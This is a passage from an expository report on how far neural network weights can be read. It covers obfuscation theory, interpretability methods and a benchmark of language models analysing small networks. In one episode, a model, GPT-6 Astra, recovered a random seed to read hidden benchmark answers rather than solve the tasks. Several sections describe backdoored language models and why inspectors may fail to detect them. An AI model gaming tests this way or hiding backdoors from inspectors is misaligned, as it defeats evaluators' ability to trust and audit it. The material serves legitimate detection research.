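AI systems produced several results about hard problems in 2026, but the ones below don't invalidate these theorems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. The backdoor theorem for arbitrary training procedures uses digital signatures, but one can build those from any one-way function, so the theorem doesn't depend on any particular scheme.

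In October, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the logic problem used to prove that checking networks is hard, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP and is not among the assumptions above.

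Lattice cryptography came closest to being broken in November, when Anthropic published new results on it. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the results include a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest settings of the current standards. The obfuscation and backdoor theorems use unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on those, quantum or otherwise, and some of its other findings strengthen the case that they are secure.

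An older and more serious problem, noted by Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022), is that a quantum computer could break SXDH, one of the assumptions behind iO. No machine large enough exists yet. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the field's main open question is whether any form of iO would withstand such a machine. All current candidates built on lattices need new assumptions, many of which have already failed.

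### The Jane Street puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street published a complete neural network, including its weights, and asked readers to work out what it did. The network took a short text and returned 0 for almost every input. Jane Street gave "vegetable dog" as a sample input and suggested starting with the last two layers.

A university student called Alex saw at once that this was a constructed network, because all the weights were whole numbers. It had about 2,500 linear layers. (*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another solver's account, counts 2,721.) The second-to-last layer contained three copies of the same 16 units, with biases that differed by 1 from copy to copy, and the last layer combined the copies with weights 1, −2 and 1. For each of 16 numbers v, the network was therefore computing

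ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where x is a fixed number stored in the biases.

| v | First term | Second term | Third term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| x + 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

If v is k above x, with k at least 1, the total is (k − 1) − 2k + (k + 1) = 0. So this is an equality test, which gives 1 if v is x and 0 for any other whole number. The last layer added the 16 test results and subtracted 15, so the output was 1 only if all 16 numbers matched. The test also defeats gradient-based search, because its output is flat at zero until v is within 1 of x, so the gradient gives no direction.

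Alex now knew what the second-to-last layer had to receive, and needed an input that would produce it. He spent hours trying to trace the circuits by hand, then gave up. Next he turned the whole network into a system of linear constraints, with a whole-number variable for the on/off state of each ReLU, and gave it to a solver, which ran without finishing.

So he simplified the network. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the units merely copied a value from the layer before, so he could merge each of them with its source. A unit with only positive incoming weights never received a negative total, so its ReLU had no effect and he could remove it. He could also combine units that had identical inputs. Together with a few similar tricks, this reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

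Next he worked out, layer by layer, the largest value that each unit could take. Many units could only be 0 or 1, so he restated the problem in pure logic, with 200,000 true/false variables, and ran a solver made for such problems. After a day the solver had reduced the problem to 20,000 variables, but it got no further.

Alex eventually made progress by thinking about the puzzle's author. A solver would probably have cracked a random network, he reasoned, so the author must have put in a function that is hard to reverse. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical periods of 48 layers. Alex asked ChatGPT about common hash functions, which turn text into a fixed-length number and are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. He ran test strings through the network, compared the second-to-last layer with the output of several hash functions, and found that md5 matched.

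He now knew the algorithm and could read the required 128-bit hash from the biases, but he still didn't know the input. He noticed that the network computed the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. He spent two days matching its units to the variables of md5 until he found the cause, an error in how the first seven layers stored the length of the text. The bug didn't help him find the input, and when he wrote to Jane Street about it, he learned that it was an accident.

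The answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space, and the puzzle contained small hints of this. Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, but he found the answer with a longer list. According to the other solver, the words are "bitter lesson", the title of a well-known essay on AI. That solver's program took 1.2 seconds, but it tried phrases from that essay first, so the time is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle was.

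Knowing the algorithm did not give Alex the input that triggers it. He understood the network thoroughly, including a bug that its maker had missed, and he still had to guess the input. He could guess it only because its maker had chosen two words. If the input had been 55 random characters, the same inspection would have revealed the hash function but not the input. Nobody had obfuscated the network, either, and its last two layers plainly show that it is checking for something. This is close to what the first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues describes, where an inspector can see the check but can't find an input that passes it.

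### Mild disguises

Reordering and rescaling a network's units takes almost no effort. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, November 2026) measured how much this hampers a language model that reads weights. The study used small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory between steps. Each had 1,218 weights and played a repeated game with two possible moves. A program made the plain networks by translating a strategy into weights in a regular way. Crayton made the disguised networks by shuffling and rescaling the hidden units and adding superfluous units.

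DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-sized open model, received a network's weights and, without tools, had to state the network's move after each of the fifteen possible histories of zero to three opponent moves. Guessing would get all fifteen right once in 32,768 tries. With three replies per network, the model got all fifteen right in 21 of 21 replies about seven plain networks and 13 of 15 about five disguised ones. Both failures concerned the same network, and in both the model gave the right moves shifted by one position. In a separate task, the model had to recover the whole strategy. On the six strategies that appeared in every version, it succeeded in 16 of 18 replies for plain weights and 18 of 18 for disguised ones.

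The disguise therefore made no clear difference. This isn't very surprising, because a network this small can be worked through by hand, whatever the order of its units. The disguise did interfere with a cruder method, which finds the number of states in a plain network's strategy by counting the hidden units that both receive and send signals. The disguise changes those counts. Nobody can work through a network with billions of weights by hand, so inspectors depend on shortcuts, and a mild disguise might hinder them more.

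Some companies and researchers scramble language models for a different reason, to stop a server's operator from reading users' texts. This is called architectural obfuscation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) trained a model the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights) on text in which they had secretly renumbered all the tokens. They compared it with the standard GPT-2 small on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. For example, the model has to complete "John and Mary went shopping, and John handed a bag to" with "Mary".

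One tool measures how much each part of the network pushes the output towards the right name. It identified the same layers and attention heads (the units that move information between words) in the standard and scrambled models. Another tool, activation patching, copies activations from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one to see where the answer changes. In the standard model, the results showed clearly that the answer was essentially settled by layer 8, whereas in the scrambled model they were less distinct, and layers 9 to 11 were still changing the answer. Readings of single tokens also became too noisy to reconstruct what a user had written.

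It is hard to know how much of this comes from the scrambling. The two models had different training data, which could also have affected the results, and renumbering tokens before training shouldn't make learning any harder. The agreement about individual heads is also puzzling, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable, and two separately trained models would normally use different ones for the same job. Such schemes look weak as protection in any case. Florencio and Barton cite an attack that recovers nearly all prompts from shuffled activations.

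### What strong obfuscation would cost, and whether training could produce it

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to apply iO to a real model. The theorem guarantees only that the amount is polynomial, which can still be astronomical. The podcast Zero Knowledge, introducing a team that works on making iO usable, calls it "still far from being truly practical". In a 2026 roadmap, the research group PSE aims at programs with 64 bits of input, which it describes as the first practical iO for anything too large to write out as a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 64 bits is less than four tokens of text. An inspector would also be able to tell that someone had used iO, and so had something to hide, unless the result happened to look like an ordinary trained network.

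Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce strong obfuscation like their iO-based construction by accident. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some support to this view with a proof about one kind of hidden behaviour, a backdoor that an attacker plants only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples teaches a network the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

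Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights gave consistent results. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew when the secret was a single position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a relative of the learning with errors (LWE) problem.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. It also assumes the defender has examples of triggers, which an inspector with only the weights doesn't have. A rule that is easy to learn from examples may still be very hard to read from the weights of a network that has learned it. Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that training obfuscates networks in this informal sense. They suggest that the training data might then help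 a defender more than the weights do.

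## How readable are trained networks that nobody tried to hide?

Trained networks are usually hard to read, even when nobody has disguised them. Researchers have explained a few small ones almost completely, but this required a lot of work and full knowledge of the task. Language models can now answer many exact questions about small networks, though they fail more often when the answer depends on data they don't have.

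### What a single weight means

Suppose a weight of 0.8 connects unit 212 in one layer to unit 57 in the next. It pushes unit 57 up whenever unit 212 is active, but an inspector learns very little from this without knowing what the two units respond to. Weights are easy to interpret in the first layer of an image network, because one end of each weight is the colour of a pixel and an inspector can display the weights as a small picture. Deeper in the network, neither end has an obvious meaning. *Visualizing Weights* suggests labelling each unit with an artificial image that excites it strongly. With these labels, an inspector can see from a certain unit's incoming weights that it responds to car windows above wheels. But making the labels involves running the network, so someone who reads only the weights has to do without them.

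Effects that pass through several layers are harder still to read. Inspectors can estimate them by multiplying the weights along each path between two units and adding up the results, but this ignores the activation functions and can be badly wrong. For the two-unit network that computes |x|, it gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, as if the input had no effect on the output. *Visualizing Weights* describes the same cancellation in a trained image network, where units for fine texture excite a boundary detector in some contexts and inhibit it in others. Trained networks also have many small weights. Inspectors usually look only at the largest weights, and nobody knows how much of the computation they miss.

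### More features than units

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with more features than units represents each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many units, and these directions overlap. Two units can represent three features if their activations can be negative. For example, features 1, 2 and 3 can be the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

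| Features present | Activations of the two units | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes the two negative ones. The readings are perfect for one feature at a time, weaker for two, and useless for three. So the scheme saves space with little loss of accuracy if the features rarely occur together, which is plausible for features such as DNA sequences and legal terminology in a language model's training text.

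The first unit's activation changes with all three features. There is also no reason for a feature to line up with a unit, because turning all three arrows by the same angle leaves the readings unchanged.

Cammarata disputes this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, which came largely from an image network called InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in its last layer seemed interpretable, which he blames on flaws in the architecture and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of that layer's units easy to interpret. He also thinks we can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, inspectors can study units directly, but even with a label for every unit,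 they would still have to work out the connections between them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Given a list of activations x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

where z typically has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x. Training minimizes the average of

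‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first part penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes large entries in z, which drives most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two parts. Each column of W_dec is a candidate for a feature's direction. In the example with two units, a perfect autoencoder would have three entries in z, and the columns of W_dec would be the three arrows. Researchers interpret an entry by looking at the texts that activate it, so they need white-box access and a lot of text.

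Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions. They made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a known list of 3,200. They also gave the autoencoders the correct number of directions in the list and of features active at once. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they recovered were for the most common features, so a search for a rare hidden behaviour may miss it. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while another type found 3 of the 3,200.

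Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with partly random ones, in which some of the parts usually set by training were held at or near random values. On activations from real language models, the partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, while the normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. This is mainly evidence against the scores, and it doesn't show that trained autoencoders find nothing, since even the partly random ones learned something. In one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point, which left 36% of its squared length free to change.

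An autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer's activations is also incomplete. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction usually made a language model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

The two best-known interpretability teams have since changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team used to aim to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past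 year towards work that can help with safety soon.

Sparse autoencoders are still in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and reports on a new variant. In a newer method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of directions, but the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Both methods explain activations and reveal little about individual weights.

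### A trained network that adds on a circle

The best-known trained network that people understand almost completely is a small transformer that adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has roughly 227,000 weights, based on the dimensions in the paper. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right while failing on the others. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

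The network turns numbers into angles. Write w for 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The embedding, the table that turns each input into a list of numbers, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the ReLU units combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). They approximate the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
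3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, this is only a weighted sum.
4. The network does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the results, and picks the c with the highest total. All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer.

One frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an error of 8 is a rotation of 14 × 8 = 112 of the 113 steps in a full circle, so that answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59.

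This becomes visible only after a Fourier transform of the weights, a standard calculation that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have sizeable components in the embedding, and later layers use five of them. The product of the last two weight matrices is approximately a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of its size.

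Those findings came from the weights alone. To check the middle of the computation, Nanda and colleagues ran the network and found that the formulas in step 2 account for 93–98% of the variation in the relevant activations. They also found that removing everything except the five frequencies from the output reduced the network's loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that the output weights read from the hidden units raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing (about 4.73). The account is only approximate for single units. A simple formula with one frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 hidden units, but less in the other 79.

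Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took significant manual effort. They also knew the task and could run the network on every possible input, advantages that an inspector of a large model lacks. Networks that add do not all use the same method, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work in which networks trained on the same task learned a different one, nicknamed "pizza", or several in parallel.

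### Constructed and trained networks in WEBench

Language models can now do some of this work. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested how much of it they can do with WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks about small networks. Some tasks involve identifying a property of a network or checking a claim about it. Others involve changing networks, for example by repairing a damaged one, merging two or making one smaller.

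The researchers gave each problem once to OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh conversation. Astra could write and run programs that analyze the weights, but it couldn't train anything or fit an answer to a network's outputs, and it could run the networks at most 50 times. The researchers used a hidden test to determine whether each answer passed. They excluded problems that guessing or a fixed set of simple methods could solve, and counted a failure only if they had shown that some permitted method solves that problem. Astra passed 1,218 of the 1,461 scored problems, or 83%. Counting another 149 failures for which nobody had demonstrated a solution would lower this to 76%.

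| What determines the correct answer | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a statistical model stated in the task | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 of 742 | 69% |

Astra passed all 478 instances with constructed weights, even though some of the networks had shuffled and rescaled units. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on trained networks. The other two were on a task where Astra had to write a classifier and was given no weights.

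One constructed network contained six counters, and the task was to say after how many steps each of its outputs would start to repeat. The answer could exceed 10¹³, but a permitted run covered only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods using the Chinese remainder theorem. It solved all 20 instances without running the network.

Inspecting a trained network can also reveal a good deal. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier of dog and cat breeds to photographs with some colour values deleted, without seeing any photographs. The network's file included the output variance of each of 96 filters over the training photographs. If a filter computes w·x, this variance is wᵀΣw, where the matrix Σ describes how the colour values vary together. Since w is known, each stored variance gives a linear equation for Σ. Astra solved the 96 equations,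 used the result to estimate the missing colour values from the remaining ones, and passed 49 of 50 instances.

In an early version of the benchmark, a random number generator with a short seed produced the networks' starting weights, and training left some of those weights unchanged. Astra tried to recover the seed in 25 instances and succeeded in 15, which let it regenerate the starting weights and read off hidden answers. After the researchers fixed this flaw, Astra's success at naming a classifier's shuffled outputs fell from four of five to none of five.

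### Why Astra failed

In the failures the researchers examined closely, Astra had relied on a false assumption that it either didn't check or checked in a way that couldn't reveal the error. One task was to rewrite the last layer of a 20-breed classifier so that each of ten new classes covered two similar breeds. That layer uses one row of weights to score each breed, and the classifier picks the highest-scoring breed. In all ten instances, Astra exactly or approximately averaged the two breeds' rows, and failed.

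Suppose that on a photograph of one breed, that breed's row gives a score of 10, the other breed's row gives 2, and a third class scores 7. Averaging the two rows gives 6, so the third class wins. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position gives at least 10, because the inputs to this layer are never negative. This rule passes on eight of the ten networks. When the researchers added to the task statement that the inputs are never negative, Astra found the rule by itself and passed on eight of the ten.

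In another task, Astra had to merge two classifiers, each with many units that were idle on real photographs. In the harder versions, extra training had made the idle units respond to artificial images. Astra chose which units to keep by testing them on artificial images of its own, then tested the merged network on the same images, so the test did not reveal the mistake. Two programs of 15 and 30 lines, using only the weights, solve 29 of the 30 attempts at these harder versions by keeping the units that the extra training had changed most.

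Astra often didn't run the network at all. When the answer depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of the instances where it never ran the network and 20% of those where it ran it at least once. The instances also differ in other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

### What WEBench can and cannot separate

The questions about constructed networks differed from those about trained ones, so the results don't establish that constructed networks are readable and trained ones are not. Every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used trained networks, so nobody knows how Astra would have done on comparable questions about constructed ones.

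Among networks with trained weights, the results suggest that it matters a lot whether the answer depends on unseen data. Astra failed 31% of the instances when the answer depended on such data and 6% when it did not. It also passed all 132 instances in three families where the hidden test used real images but one could solve the task by rewriting the units, without knowing what the images looked like. The difference makes sense, because whether a merged classifier works on photographs of dogs depends partly on what such photographs look like, and the weights contain only traces of that.

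Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani made the benchmark's tasks harder step by step to find where Astra's success declined, so 31% is not a typical failure rate for questions about trained networks. The networks were small, with at most about 400,000 weights for the trained ones, and none was a large language model. Newer models solve many of the instances that Astra failed. Isolating the effect of training would require asking the same question about constructed and trained networks that compute the same function.

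### Recovering programs from compiled networks

Transformers compiled from programs present about as little of this difficulty as a transformer can. A tool called Tracr compiles programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights that carry out the same steps. One researcher generated random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer on about 550,000 pairs of programs and weights to translate the weights back into code.

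The decompiler reproduced the original program exactly in 26% of cases. But a program can be written in different ways and still do the same thing, for example with independent steps in a different order. Of all the decompiler's outputs, 91% ran without error and 73% did the same thing as the original program.

The decompiler took only weights as input, and its output could be checked against a known correct answer. Its 73% is a good result for a first attempt. However, compiled weights are mostly zeros arranged in regular patterns, with no superposition. The researcher also left out the largest networks and the many programs that Tracr couldn't compile properly. The decompiler had about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiled, a ratio that would be hopeless for a large language model. The method also needs a huge number of networks with known programs, and trained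 networks don't come with such programs.

### Training networks to be legible

Another approach is to change the training so that the network is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models for Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

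They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text in code with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did it well while every other unit was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (units and similar parts) and nine connections. In an early layer, one unit is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could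 have found this circuit without examples of the task.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. This is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism, because they predicted errors on inputs outside the original task. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

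Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. They also spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. In early work, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark.

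Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, noted where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

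On the strictest count, only 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had such a rule. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, trained on simple stories, and 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture. For Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, it was 0.4%. These rules explain when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

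## What have purpose-built tools read from weights?

Researchers have used purpose-built tools to tell from weights how accurate a network is, how it was trained, what it learned from fine-tuning and, in very small networks, whether it contains a backdoor. The answers tend to get less reliable as the questions get more specific. Most of the tools also require something an inspector may not have, such as thousands of similar networks with known answers, or the original model before fine-tuning.

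### Accuracy and training settings

One can estimate a network's accuracy without running it. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained nearly 120,000 small image classifiers, about 30,000 on each of four public image datasets. Each classifier had 4,970 weights in four layers. The researchers picked the training settings at random, so the networks ranged from useless to fairly good. For each layer, they computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the multiplying weights, and the same seven numbers for the biases, giving 56 numbers per network. To predict accuracy from these numbers, they fitted a standard predictor made of many small decision trees to half of the networks and tested it on the other half.

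They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictor) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average)

so 0 is no better than a constant guess and 1 is perfect. On the four collections, the predictor scored between 0.984 and 0.993. At 0.984, a typical prediction misses by about 13% of the standard deviation of the accuracies, since √0.016 ≈ 0.13.

The predictor did slightly worse (0.970 to 0.989) when given all 4,970 weights instead of the 56 statistics, although the statistics contain nothing that isn't in the weights. This is another case where a calculation increases usable information. Unterthiner and colleagues point out that finding percentiles requires sorting, which their predictors presumably can't do by themselves.

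Part of the task was easy, though, because many of the networks had learned nothing and were right about 10% of the time, as expected from guessing among ten classes. Among networks trained on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs with two popular training algorithms, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in every other one. All biases started at zero, so a small value probably just means that training made little progress. Spotting such failures raises R² a lot and is easier than ranking two good networks.

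The predictor also did worse on unfamiliar networks. Unterthiner and colleagues measured how well it ranked networks using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. When they fitted it to networks trained on one image dataset and tested it on networks trained on another, τ was between 0.60 and 0.80. A τ of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs were in the right order. On 216 much larger networks of a different design, τ fell to between 0.28 and 0.59.

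Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 image classifiers with random training settings, then trained other networks to identify those settings from the weights. These networks could identify with fairly high accuracy, from all 92,868 weights of a classifier, which of five sets of images it had learned from, which algorithm had adjusted its weights, which activation function it used and how its starting weights had been chosen. They couldn't reliably identify the batch size, the number of examples used for each adjustment.

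A stretch of 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network, was enough for much of this, even when the position of the stretch and the network's architecture varied. The best clues to the training images were in how sharply neighbouring weights differ in the first layer. Eilertsen and colleagues connect this to the strength of the edges in the images. They also warn that such methods can reveal private details of how someone trained a model. However, the training images were identified only by choosing among five known sets, which is much easier than describing an unknown set.

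Both studies treated the weights as a plain list of numbers, so their predictors had to cope with reorderings of a network's units, which change the list but not the function. Later work built this symmetry into the predictor, according to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some methods treat the network as a graph, with units as points and weights as the links between them, and give the same result whatever the order of the units. Others avoid the problem by probing the network with a few specially chosen inputs and looking at the outputs, so they no longer rely on the weights alone. The field has also moved from analyzing weights to generating them, using one network to produce the weights of another. Han and colleagues list scaling to large models among the field's open questions.

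### What a weight difference reveals

An inspector who also has the base model (the model before fine-tuning) can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version. Suppose the absolute-value network has a third unit whose outgoing weight is 0, and someone changes that weight to 50. The difference between the two versions is zero everywhere except for a single 50, which identifies the unit with the backdoor. In a language model with billions of weights, the subtraction removes nearly everything the model learned before fine-tuning, so the inspector only has to explain the change.

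Subtraction works because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so unit 212 of the fine-tuned model is still recognisably unit 212 of the base. Two models trained separately would have their units in unrelated orders, so the difference between their weights would be meaningless. Subtraction also doesn't help find a hidden behaviour that was already in the base model, because it cancels out.

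Fine-tuning usually changes many weights a little, so inspectors need a way to find the main changes. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes a matrix as a sum of simple ones. If ΔW is the difference between the fine-tuned and the base version of a weight matrix, then

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

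Each term detects one pattern v in the incoming activations and adds another pattern u to the output, with strength σ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 patterns, or directions, for a model with 32 layers.

They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record, for each direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two patterns match, from −1 to 1) with the model's activations. They flag any later input whose similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the n-th one sets a new high or low for a given direction is 2/n, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

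They tested this on nine groups of language models backdoored to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight groups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, perhaps because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations, and the result was much better with other trigger words. The method flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs in all nine groups.

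It was less consistent on three models that developers had fine-tuned to forget something. It flagged 91% of responses to questions about Harry Potter in one and 95% of responses to harmful requests in another, but only 36% of responses about hazardous biology and computer security in the third. In that model, removing some of the directions from the activations restored 77% of its original performance on the biology questions, so the fine-tuning had left the knowledge in the weights.

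Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit three public chat models, OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, without looking for anything in particular. They ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model summarize the ones that scored highest and lowest in each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. When the researchers tried 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

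The number of directions is only a rough guide to what fine-tuning taught a model. OLMo had the fewest emoji directions, but it used emoji much more often than Llama. It had no directions about politics, although roughly 2–4% of its fine-tuning data was on that subject. The audit also finds only behaviour that occurs in the conversations. The weight difference contains a direction for a backdoor even if nobody triggers it, but an inspector who never sees the trigger has no text that shows what the direction is for.

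Zhong and Raghunathan's method was less reliable without the base model. They applied the same decomposition to the fine-tuned weights themselves, for five of the backdoored models on which the subtraction method had flagged nearly every triggered response. They also allowed about 10% false alarms instead of 1%. The method still flagged every triggered response in two of the models, but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the other three. Since 7% is below the false-alarm rate, the method was useless for that model. They suspect that noise left over from the random starting weights hides the changes made by fine-tuning.

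### Asking a model what it was fine-tuned on

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, get a description in words by training the model to describe its own fine-tuning, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first make many fine-tuned versions M₁, M₂, … of the same base model, each with a known answer yᵢ to a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?" They then train a single adapter A to minimize the average of

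−log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)

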